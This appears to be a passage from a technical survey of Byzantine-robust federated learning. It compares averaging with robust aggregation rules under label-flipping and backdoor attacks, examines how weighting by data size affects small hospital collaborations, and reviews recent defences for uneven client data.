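For this kind of classifier, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the length of the largest average image on any client, where $K$ is the number of classes. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, they prove that $\xi$ is at least $(1-1/R)(1-1/K)$ times the length of the largest average image on an honest client, where $R$ is the number of honest clients. With ten classes and nine honest clients, these factors are 6.3 and 0.8, so $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$ if the poisoned client's images have a similar overall brightness.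 In their experiments with one class per client, $A$ and $\xi$ were nearly equal.

### Comparing the errors

If $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient and $\tilde g$ the average poisoned one, plain averaging gives the server $(1-\delta)\bar g + \delta\tilde g$. This differs from $\bar g$ by $\delta(\tilde g - \bar g)$, whose length is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule gives a result within $\rho\xi$ of $\bar g$, where $\xi$ bounds the largest honest deviation and $\rho$ is a constant of the rule. When up to a third of clients are poisoned, $\rho$ cannot be lower than $\delta/(1-2\delta)$.

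Peng and colleagues prove that these errors carry over to training. However long it runs, the average squared gradient of the honest loss may stay at the following levels, up to constant factors:

$$\text{mean: } \delta^2A^2 \qquad \text{robust rule: } \rho^2\xi^2 \qquad \text{lower bound: } \delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

The first two are upper bounds. The lower bound applies to any algorithm that isn't given the identities of the poisoned clients. Its proof uses two indistinguishable situations, as do the proofs of the general lower bounds for Byzantine clients.

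Suppose 10% of clients have poisoned labels. The lowest possible $\rho$ is then 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The table leaves out the constants.

| Honest data | $\xi$ | $A$ | Mean | Best possible robust rule | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00016 | 0.0001 |
| Very different | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 | 0.01 |

When honest clients have similar data, the robust rule's bound is 64 times lower than the mean's, so the usual advice holds. When their data are very different, the mean matches the lower bound and the robust rule is slightly worse. The table favors robust rules, since the common ones have higher proven values of $\rho$ than the one used here. For the trimmed mean with nine honest clients, Peng and colleagues prove only $\rho = 1.125$, which makes its bound 81 times larger than the one shown. However, a proven bound may be far above the error in practice.

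The theory also shows why an operator's classification of careless clients matters. Suppose 10% of clients are malicious and another 20% are careless. If the careless clients count as poisoned, $\delta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which makes the factor $\delta^2$ in the mean's bound 9 times larger and the lowest possible $\rho^2$ 36 times larger. If the careless clients count as honest, $\delta$ stays at 0.1, but their wrong labels add to $\xi$ and become part of what the model is trained to fit.

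### Experiments with one poisoned client

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten clients, one of them poisoned. They trained a single-layer classifier and a small network on MNIST, and a larger network on CIFAR-10. In the static attack, the poisoned client changed each label $b$ to $9-b$. In the dynamic attack, it gave each image the label to which the current global model assigned the lowest probability. The robust rules were the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. FABA discards outlying updates, while LFighter clusters clients' gradients and drops the smaller and denser groups as probable label flippers.

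With evenly divided data, most methods came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, though the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for the single-layer classifier. With a mildly uneven Dir(1) split, FABA and LFighter did best for that classifier, and the mean matched them on CIFAR-10. When each client held one class, the mean did best on every task, and the trimmed mean failed on both networks. The mean also generally did best in this setting with two or three poisoned clients.

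In the one-class setting, even the mean gave lower accuracy than training without an attack. The poisoned client held every training image of its class, so no aggregation rule could have taught the model to recognise that class, which makes up about a tenth of the test images.

Another experiment varied both the split and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. The table gives accuracy in percent for the small network on MNIST.

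| Split | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(5) | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Dir(5) | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Dir(0.03) | None | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Dir(0.03) | 40% | 93.9 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Dir(0.03) | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| Dir(0.01) | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
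| Dir(0.01) | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| Dir(0.01) | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The rows with 40% of labels flipped are the closest match to a careless client. On the two most uneven splits, the mean lost less than half a point of accuracy when that client was present. Switching to a robust rule lowered accuracy by between 1 and 14 points even with no labels flipped. An operator who has very uneven clients and mainly expects sloppy labelling therefore loses more accuracy from the robust rule than from the bad labels.

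However, the paper's title is too sweeping. When the poisoned client flipped every label, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points at Dir(0.1), 8 at Dir(0.05) and 11 at Dir(0.03). At Dir(0.03), LFighter's accuracy rose from 83% to 94% when the share of flipped labels went from 80% to 100%. A client that flips every label probably stands out enough for LFighter to drop it. When the client flips fewer labels, LFighter seems to drop honest clients with unusual digits instead.

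### Where the result stops

The case for the mean depends on clients following the protocol, which the server usually cannot check. A client that flips its labels and then multiplies its update by 10 increases the disturbance roughly tenfold and the error bound about 100-fold. If the multiplier is unlimited, so is $A$, and plain averaging is again as fragile as Blanchard and colleagues showed. Capping the length of every update would keep $A$ finite, but whether the mean would still beat the robust rules depends on how $A$ compares with $\xi$.

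The analysis also assumes that all clients hold the same number of samples and take part in every round. If client sampling makes the poisoned share $\delta$ vary, the mean should perform better than the robust rules, because its error grows steadily with $\delta$, while the trimmed mean's error bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches one half.

The result does not cover backdoors. An attacker who adds a small square to some images and relabels them may cause only a limited disturbance, since pixel values also have a maximum. But the theorems bound only the gradient of the honest clients' loss, which a backdoor need not affect.

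## Unequal data volumes and the weight each client carries

Most of the proofs and experiments described so far give every client the same amount of data or the same weight. When amounts differ, a client with little data sends a noisier update, so it can look suspicious even if it is honest. A client with a lot of data has more influence under any rule that weights updates by dataset size, so it can do more damage if it turns malicious. A server can remove this extra influence by weighting all clients equally, as Ye and colleagues did when they tested detection defences, but updates from clients with little data will still be noisier.

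The most detailed evidence comes from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a study of small groups of hospitals. It uses three datasets from *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022), whose seven medical datasets each have two to six clients. *FLamby* gives tissue slides as an example of data that artificial splits may not imitate well. The slides vary with a hospital's patients and with how it stains, stores and scans the samples, and some causes of variation may be unknown.

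| Dataset | Task | Clients | Training samples per client | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Heart-Disease | Detect heart disease | 4 hospitals | 199, 172, 85, 30 | 40.9% |
| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | Rank breast cancer patients by risk of death | 6 regions | 248, 164, 156, 129, 129, 40 | 28.6% |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Identify types of skin lesion | 6 centres | 9,930, 3,163, 2,691, 1,807, 655, 351 | 53.4% |

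### Small clients send noisier updates

A client's gradient is an average over its samples. If single-sample gradients have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The skin centre with 351 images therefore has $\sqrt{9{,}930/351} \approx 5.3$ times the sampling error of the one with 9,930.

This affects how a server should interpret an unusual update. If clients draw their data from the same distribution, an honest client with many samples should land close to the others, so a large distance is good evidence of an attack. An honest client with few samples may land far away by chance. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, built a rule on this reasoning. Given the clients' gradients $X_i$, the server looks for the point $s$ that minimises

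$$\sum_i n_i\,\phi_i(\|s - X_i\|), \qquad \phi_i(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & u \le T_i \\ T_i u - \tfrac12 T_i^2 & u > T_i \end{cases}$$

Each client pulls the result towards its own gradient. Up to the distance $T_i$, the pull grows with distance, as it does in an ordinary average. Beyond $T_i$ it stays constant, as it does in a geometric median, so a client gains nothing by sending an extreme value. The threshold depends on the client's size:

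$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{M}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The cap applies at a higher threshold for smaller clients. The paper's experiments on unequal data used $T_0 = 0$ and $M = 2$, which would give a threshold of 0.02 for the largest skin centre and 0.11 for the smallest. A client's maximum influence is $n_iT_i$, or $2\sqrt{n_i}$ with these settings. The largest centre's maximum influence would therefore be 5.3 times that of the smallest, although it has 28 times as many images. It would have 34% of the total possible influence, compared with 53.4% of the data.

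Zhao and colleagues proved that unequal sizes need not make the error much worse when attackers are few. Let $\epsilon$ be the attackers' share of clients or their share of samples, whichever is larger. The error bound multiplies the term due to attackers by $1/\sqrt{1-2\epsilon}$ for equal sizes and $1/(1-2\epsilon)$ for unequal ones. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ these factors are 1.29 and 1.67, but at $\epsilon = 0.45$ they are 3.2 and 10. Unequal sizes can also raise $\epsilon$ itself. If the largest skin centre is malicious, its share of the samples makes $\epsilon$ 0.534 even though five of the six clients are honest, so the guarantee no longer applies.

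Zhao and colleagues randomly divided data among 500 clients in unequal amounts, with 20% of the clients malicious. On handwritten digits, their rule performed almost as well as it had with equal amounts, while the other robust rules did somewhat worse. They tested only one attack in this setting, the one they had designed against their own rule. With 500 clients, no single client has much of the data, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would perform with six hospitals.

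Real hospitals also differ in ways that larger samples don't remove. When clients have moderately different distributions, the error bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i n_i^2}/N$, where $N$ is the total number of samples. This ratio is 0.41 for six equal clients and 0.59 for the six skin centres. By this measure, the size-weighted average cancels out the centres' differences only about as well as an average of three equal centres would. A large hospital with unusual patients may stay far from the others however many images it has, yet it gets the smallest threshold.

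### When one client holds most of the weight

To compute a weighted median for a parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, adds up their weights starting from the smallest value, and takes the value at which the sum passes half the total weight. In the skin dataset, the five smaller centres together have 46.6% of the weight. The sum therefore can't pass half until it includes the largest centre, which Malkani calls centre 0, and always passes half when it does. This is true for every parameter, so the weighted median is centre 0's update.

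The weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates, gives the same result. Moving a distance $r$ away from centre 0's update adds $0.534r$ to the sum and reduces the other five centres' share by at most $0.466r$, so the median is centre 0's update.

Centred clipping averages the updates that fall within its radius, so an honest centre 0 does not completely determine the result. But the rule limits each client's pull to its weight times the radius, so if centre 0 attacks, it can pull harder than all the honest centres combined.

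When clients are weighted, robustness therefore depends on the attackers' share of the total weight, not their share of the clients. Pillutla and colleagues define the level of corruption as this share, $\theta$, and their error bound for the geometric median contains the factor $1/(1-2\theta)^2$. The factor is 2.25 for one attacker among six equal clients, but 5.5 if the attacker is the largest region in the breast cancer dataset, which has 28.6% of the weight. It is 4 for one attacker among four equal clients, but 30 if the attacker is the largest heart hospital, which has 40.9%. The bound does not cover an attack by centre 0.

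Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, give a general definition of weighted robust rules with the same limit of half the weight. They focus mainly on training in which fast machines send more updates than slow ones, but suggest that weights could also help when clients use different amounts of data per step. An operator has to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra dependence on large clients.

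### Eight rules tested on real hospital splits

Malkani tested plain averaging and seven robust rules, each with and without size weights. The robust rules were the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, centred clipping and Bulyan. Bulyan uses Krum to choose a set of candidate updates, then averages them after trimming extreme values.

Some of these rules need more clients than a small collaboration has. To withstand $f$ attackers, Krum and Multi-Krum need at least $2f+3$ clients and Bulyan needs $4f+3$. With one attacker, these minimums are five and seven, so the four heart hospitals are too few for either version of Krum, and none of the three datasets has enough clients for Bulyan. Four clients are enough for the trimmed mean, but dropping the highest and lowest values leaves two, whose average is the median.

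The study included 54,214 training runs. Malkani made each hospital or region the attacker in turn, and then each possible pair of them. Choosing attackers at random would have mixed the effect of which hospital attacked with ordinary variation between runs. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, sent a reversed fraction of the average honest update, or kept their malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. All of these attacks were meant to damage the model generally, and none planted a backdoor.

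The weighted versions of the median, geometric median and centred clipping use the weights in the robust calculation itself. The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum count clients equally when dropping inputs, then weight what is left.

With no attack, weighting each hospital by its data size improved the accuracy of plain averaging by 3.4 points on the heart data and 5.2 points on the skin images. On the breast cancer data, it raised the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, by 0.6 points. A server that counts all hospitals equally gives up these gains.

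But under the weighted median and geometric median, centre 0 alone determines the result, as the calculation above implies. Switching from weighted averaging to the weighted median lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% on centre 1's patients and from 48.8% to 33.5% on centre 4's. When any of the five smaller centres left the collaboration, its accuracy on its own patients fell by at most 0.7 points, so these centres gained almost nothing from taking part.

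A client can also end up with more than half the data when another client leaves. None of the heart hospitals has a majority at first, but Hungary's share rises to 59.9% if Cleveland drops out, and Cleveland's rises to 63.4% if Hungary does. A server that checks the shares only at the start would miss this change.

### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the other hospitals lose its honest data as well as suffering the attack. A simple before-and-after comparison blames the attack for both. Malkani separated them with control runs in which the hospital was absent. If $M$ is the model's score, then

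$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{control}})}_{\text{attack damage}}$$

In the control runs, the absent hospital still drew its random batches but did not train on them. The other hospitals therefore processed the same batches in all three runs, except in those with the random-noise attack. Without this matching, ordinary differences between runs could hide a small effect.

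The table shows how many points the score fell when the largest client attacked. A negative number means the score rose. The table excludes attacks built from the average of all updates, because that average includes the attacker's own honest update and so restores some of the missing data.

| Rule | Heart, lost data | Heart, attack | Breast cancer, lost data | Breast cancer, attack | Skin, lost data | Skin, attack |
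|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Plain average, weighted | 1.9 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 25.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 19.1 | −0.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median, weighted | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.1 | −0.3 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | 20.6 | −6.0 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Geometric median | 15.0 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
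| Geometric median, weighted | 5.3 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Centred clipping | 19.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

On the skin images, the four unweighted robust rules in the table lost 10.9 to 13.3 points of accuracy in total, but only 2.3 to 3.8 of those points came from the attack. Without the control runs, these rules would have looked like failed defences. The attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points under the weighted versions of the median, geometric median and centred clipping. Under the weighted median, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

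The weighted trimmed mean lost only 3.0 points to the attack because the weights don't affect what it drops. This supports Malkani's advice to apply size weights only after filtering, or to use unweighted centred clipping.

Weighting also made attacks worse in the breast cancer data, where no region holds close to half the total weight. The damage roughly doubled for the median and geometric median and rose by about 60% for centred clipping. An operator therefore can't treat half the weight as a safe limit.

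Malkani describes the part of the loss caused by missing data in the heart results as unavoidable. But when Cleveland was absent, the weighted average lost only 1.9 points, while the median lost 19.1. The same patients were missing in both cases, so most of the median's loss must come from how it combines the three remaining hospitals, one of which has just 30 training patients. The negative attack figures fit this explanation, because an attacker changes which honest values the filter keeps, and sometimes the result is better than without the attacker.

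With only four hospitals, the unweighted robust rules also offered little protection on average. Across all attackers and attacks on the heart data, their final accuracy was 64.1% to 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging. An attack that kept its updates within the spread of honest ones hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median.

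Weighting clients by data size can help when the attackers are small. When two of the five smaller skin centres attacked together, the unweighted median lost 6.6 points and the weighted median lost none, because centre 0 alone determined its result. On the breast cancer data, weighting also reduced the damage from attacking pairs that did not include the largest region, although those figures are noisier. A weighted rule therefore relies on the largest clients being honest. That may be reasonable if the largest hospital also runs the server, since the others already have to trust it.

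### Who loses influence when nobody attacks

Robust rules also reduce the influence of honest clients. Malkani measured this by dividing each client's actual influence on the result by its nominal share, so a value of 0.5 means the client has half its nominal share. The table shows the client with the lowest value under each unweighted rule when all clients were honest.

| Rule | Heart | Breast cancer | Skin |
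|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |

These rules penalise the clients whose updates are furthest from the rest. Among the heart hospitals, that was Switzerland, the smallest, as the theory of sampling noise would suggest. On the other two datasets, it was mostly larger clients, including centre 0, the largest skin centre, and West and South, the second and third largest regions in the breast cancer data. Malkani attributes the distance to differences in local data and in the size of the training steps. Sampling noise was evidently not the main cause on those two datasets, so a threshold that is stricter for larger clients could penalise these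 honest clients even more.

Centre 0's loss of influence benefited the smallest skin centre. Accuracy on that centre's patients rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median, though the centre had only 88 test images. Overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Unweighted centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the skin and breast cancer data and beat it by 2.5 points on the heart data.

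Krum did much worse than plain averaging because it returns a single client's update. On the breast cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, which has 40 training patients, in nearly three out of four rounds, 4.4 times as often as if it had chosen all clients equally. The concordance index was 69.0 under Krum and 82.0 under plain averaging.

Weighting hospitals by data size lowers accuracy at the small ones. On the heart data, weighting the plain average by size raised overall accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. Under the weighted median, the Swiss hospital had no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%.

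Excluding an honest hospital can be much worse for its patients. In the control runs, leaving out a hospital lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34.4 points on the heart data and 42.0 points on the skin images. A detector that wrongly drops a hospital in every round could do similar harm.

These results come from simple models trained by four or six clients. The heart and breast cancer models are linear, and the skin model is a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network. Retraining the full network might change the distances between updates. The breast cancer test data include only 32 deaths, so the regional figures for that cancer are unreliable. Malkani also assumes that every hospital reports its true size.

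### Dataset sizes the server cannot check

Weighting clients by data size relies on figures that they report themselves, and a false figure is more serious than an ordinary bad update. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview from signal processing, points out that a false figure corrupts the aggregation rule as well as the client's own contribution. If ten clients have equal amounts of data and one claims three times its true amount, its weight rises from 10% to 25%.

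A client may exaggerate its data volume to earn more, without intending to sabotage the model. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) observes that if rewards depend on self-reported data volumes, dishonest reporting is the best strategy for a self-interested client. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025), Wu, Jin and colleagues found that a single client that tripled its reported data volume, but did nothing else wrong, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 to 3.8 points under four training methods.

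The simplest remedy is to ignore the reported sizes, as *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) and many other defences do, because sizes are hard to verify. But the server then loses the accuracy that weighting provides, and clients with little data count as much as everyone else. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that accuracy fell under all four defences they tested when a large minority of clients had little data. Some of that loss probably came from having less training data overall, which a control run like Malkani's would have shown.

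Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, propose a compromise. The server keeps the reported sizes but caps them at some value $U$. It chooses the largest $U$ for which no fraction $\alpha$ of the clients can have more than a share $\alpha^*$ of the total weight:

$$\frac{\text{capped weight of the largest } \alpha K \text{ clients}}{\text{capped weight of all } K \text{ clients}} \le \alpha^*$$

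For the skin centres, suppose that no single centre may have more than 40% of the weight. The other five have 8,667 images in total, so the cap is 5,778 images, which is 40% of 5,778 + 8,667. This would also stop an honest centre 0 from deciding every update. Protecting against two attackers requires a much lower cap. To keep any two centres to 40% together, the server has to lower it to 1,006, which gives four of the six centres equal weight. Honest clients can still train on all their data, since the cap changes only how much their updates count.

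Portnoy and colleagues compared capping clients' reported data sizes, using them in full and ignoring them, on digit recognition and next-character prediction in Shakespeare's plays. Their caps allowed for 10% of clients being malicious. Without an attack, capping was about as accurate as using the full sizes, while ignoring sizes reduced accuracy, especially with the median. When a single attacker greatly exaggerated its size and the server used that figure uncapped, accuracy collapsed even with the weighted median and trimmed mean. Combining the cap with either of these robust rules prevented the collapse, with almost no loss of accuracy. The cap needs to be paired with a robust rule because plain averaging remains vulnerable to extreme updates.

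Another approach is to check the data volume a client reports. Wu and colleagues estimate it from how far the client's parameters move in training, since more data means more steps. Dividing the total movement by the typical movement per step gives a rough number of steps. A small network on the client supplies a correction factor, which the server compares with values from its own trial runs. In their tests, this restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But the client calculates the correction factor itself, and a client that lies about its data volume might falsify the factor too. Secure hardware could certify the calculation, though *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* warns that this may be impractical on phones and other small devices.

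The server can also avoid using reported sizes as fixed weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes a method that learns the weights during training and caps each one. Malkani's weighted trimmed mean still uses the sizes, but it limits the harm from a false one. The server first drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter, so if there are at most $f$ attackers, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest ones. An exaggerated size can then pull the average towards one end of that range but not beyond it.

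## Defences built for uneven data

Most of the detectors and robust rules described so far are designed for clients with similar data, and they weaken when honest updates spread apart. Newer defences are designed to handle this spread. Some reduce it before the server filters updates, and others try to identify which differences come from honest data. A third group checks for signs of the backdoor itself, and a fourth lets each client keep part of its own model.

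### Averaging updates before filtering them

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in the paper that introduced the mimic attack. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and passes only the averages to a robust aggregation rule. Averaging makes the inputs more alike, so the rule has to tolerate less variation between honest clients.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, averages updates that are close to each other instead of averaging random groups. If the server expects up to $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself.

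Suppose four honest clients send +1 and four send −1, so the honest mean is 0. A ninth, malicious client may copy a +1 client or send an extreme value such as 100. The table shows the median in each case.

| Attacker sends | Median alone | After buckets of three | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 or −0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.33 or −0.33, but 1 in one grouping out of seven | 0 |

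Both steps help here, but bucketing usually fails if a second client is malicious. Nine clients make only three buckets of three, and the two attackers land in different buckets three times out of four. They then control two of the three averages, and so the median. In general, $f$ attackers can spoil $f$ buckets, so the server needs more than $2f$ buckets to keep most of them clean. With two attackers it needs at least five, so nine clients can be grouped in pairs at most.

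Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that bucketing clients in pairs lowers the breakdown point from 50% to 25% of clients. For buckets of three, it is about 17%. Ye and colleagues tested detectors with 30% malicious clients, a share that would be too high for either bucket size.

Mixing doesn't multiply the attackers' share, but its guarantee has limits too. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ when the malicious share is below

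$$\frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa}$$

This is always less than one ninth. For the geometric median, the proven coefficient gives about 9%. Mixing may still help above that level, because the condition comes from worst-case bounds that are often loose.

### Two aggregation rules from 2026

Wang and colleagues also propose a rule of their own. They show that centred clipping is equivalent to the Huber rule, in which a distant update keeps a constant pull on the result. Their truncated-quadratic rule removes that pull. Starting from an estimate $v$, the server repeatedly computes

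$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\|x_i - v\|\le\tau}(x_i - v)$$

so updates further away than the radius $\tau$ have no influence at all.

The scattered honest values used earlier were −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 1. Suppose two attackers each send −10. With the radius from the paper's theory, clipping settles at −0.26, while the truncated rule ignores both attackers and returns 1. If the attackers send −2 instead, their values fall inside the radius, and both rules return the plain average of all nine values, 0.33.

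So the new rule mainly helps against obvious outliers. In the first case, clipping's error of 1.26 equals the error that the best possible coefficient allows for these values, so clipping does no worse than the worst case that any rule must allow for. The radius depends on the honest mean and variance, which the server has to estimate. Wang and colleagues give a method for this and report that their rule did better than its competitors in most tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

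Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, shrink the spread by bending every update towards a reference direction $r$. In their version for honest clients, $r$ is a running average of past updates, and an update $g$ becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}\,r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\cos(g,r))$$

With $c = 0.5$, an update at right angles to the reference becomes an equal mix of the two. The reference entirely replaces an update that points the opposite way. BR-DRAG, the version for use under attack, takes the reference from a small vetted dataset on the server.

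This makes a reversed update harmless, but it also removes part of what an honest client with rare data could have contributed. As with FLTrust, the effect on these clients depends heavily on whether the server's dataset covers data like theirs. Xiao and colleagues report that BR-DRAG outperformed FLTrust and the geometric median under severe skew and with many malicious clients. Their convergence proof concerns overall loss, which a backdoor does not have to raise.

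### Modelling the honest differences

A server could also compare each client only with clients that have similar data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, do this by inferring each client's classes from its update. (They are a different group from the one behind the truncated-quadratic rule.)

The inference uses the gradient of the last layer. For each image, the part of the gradient for a class depends on the difference $p - y$ described earlier. Reversing the sign and adding up over a client's images gives, for class $c$, roughly

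$$u_c \approx n_c - \sum_j p_c(x_j)$$

if all images produce signals of similar strength. This is the number of images with that label minus the number the model expected. Suppose a client has 80 cats and 20 dogs, and an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The score is 70 for cats, 10 for dogs and −10 for everything else.

BoBa then forms one cluster per class from clients with plenty of data in that class. A client can belong to several clusters. The algorithm trims the clusters so that they have similar sizes and each client belongs to a similar number of them, since otherwise some clients would collect more votes than others. Within each cluster, the server gives a vote to each client's nearest neighbours, and a client's total votes determine its weight in the average.

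The experiments used 50 clients, five of them malicious, with ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, the four attacks succeeded 18% to 96% of the time under plain averaging and at most 0.9% of the time with BoBa. The figure in the paper's abstract, below 0.1%, is too low for CIFAR-10. The inferred classes were all correct at the default level of skew, but that level was mild because the researchers divided 60% of the data evenly and sorted only the rest by class. Attack success stayed low at the other levels of skew they tried.

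Wang and colleagues tested two attackers who knew something about the defence. One made all malicious clients send the same update, and the other pretended to have plenty of data from every class. Neither did much better than an ordinary attack, because votes don't rise with the degree of similarity and every client belongs to about the same number of clusters.

An attacker could instead concentrate on one cluster. In Ye and colleagues' one-class test, every malicious client labelled its images "frog", so BoBa would place all of these clients in the frog cluster. With 25 clients per round and 30% of them malicious, that cluster would have seven or eight attackers and about two honest clients. Clustering by label also doesn't address feature skew, since two hospitals with the same diagnoses can have very different scanners.

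FLBuff, a defence by Lyu and colleagues, assumes that skew and backdoors move updates differently. Skew should push honest updates a short distance in all directions, while a backdoor should push malicious ones a long way in one direction. A detector trained to leave a wide gap around honest updates from even data should then have room in that gap for those from uneven data.

The server runs a small auxiliary dataset through each client's model and records the output of the second-to-last layer. It passes these outputs to an encoder $\mathcal{G}$, which it has trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. For two honest examples $b_i$ and $b_j$ and malicious examples $m_z$, the training loss is

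$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathcal{G}(b_i)^\top\mathcal{G}(b_j)/\tau}}{e^{\mathcal{G}(b_i)^\top\mathcal{G}(b_j)/\tau} + \sum_z e^{\mathcal{G}(b_i)^\top\mathcal{G}(m_z)/\tau}}$$

This loss falls as honest examples become more similar to each other and less similar to malicious ones. The malicious training examples all came from one simple attack on evenly divided data.

Each update then votes for the nearest half of the others, and an update's weight grows exponentially with the votes it receives. An update with seven votes gets 55 times the weight of one with three. BoBa converts votes to trust scores in the same way. It also discards updates from clients whose trust score was below the median in the previous round. Under either method, an honest client with unusual data could lose almost all its influence.

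Lyu and colleagues tested four datasets with one even split of client data and five uneven ones, including noise and quantity skew. The same detector kept the success rate of all four attacks at or below 1.42%, including three it had not been trained on.

The attack success rate of about 1% on CIFAR-10 is lower than ordinary mistakes would suggest. With uneven data and no attack, the model's accuracy was 65% to 68%. A clean model with 66% accuracy mislabels 34% of images, so on average it gives each of the nine wrong labels to almost 4% of all images. The model may rarely have chosen the target label, or the test may have left out images the model already got wrong, as BoBa's test did.

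The researchers also tested an attacker that tried to keep its updates and their second-to-last-layer outputs close to the honest average. Its success rate never exceeded 1.86%. A harder test would let the attacker train against the encoder, since the encoder's output determines the votes. The label skew was also milder than the Dir(0.1) split on which all nine detectors failed in Ye and colleagues' study. The basic assumption may fail at that level, because they found that skew could change an update more than a backdoor did.

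### Looking for the backdoor itself

*Defending the Edge* starts from the idea that a backdoor has to work reliably for many rounds. Malicious clients therefore train their models to respond to the trigger in a fixed way, which should make their internal outputs vary less than those of honest clients.

The paper's defence, FeRA, passes 64 images through each client's model and the global model and compares the second-to-last layer. It flags a client that meets three conditions at once:

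- The change in its internal outputs is in the lower half of that round's clients, by a score that combines its total size with its spread in the main direction.
- Its parameters are in the lower half for alignment with the global model.
- Its parameters are in the top 40% for similarity to some other client.

If these measures were unrelated, about 10% of honest clients would meet all three conditions by chance. FeRA limits the harm to honest clients by multiplying flagged updates by 0.1 instead of dropping them. A separate test flags clients whose outputs vary far more than the median client's, to catch attackers who enlarge their updates.

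The table gives FeRA's average results, in percent, against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often a clean model of the same accuracy would predict any given wrong label, on average.

| Split | Main accuracy | Attack success | Ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.1) | 79.8 | 7.63 | 2.2 |
| Dir(0.2) | 85.0 | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| Dir(0.5) | 90.8 | 1.70 | 1.0 |
| Even | 91.8 | 1.47 | 0.9 |

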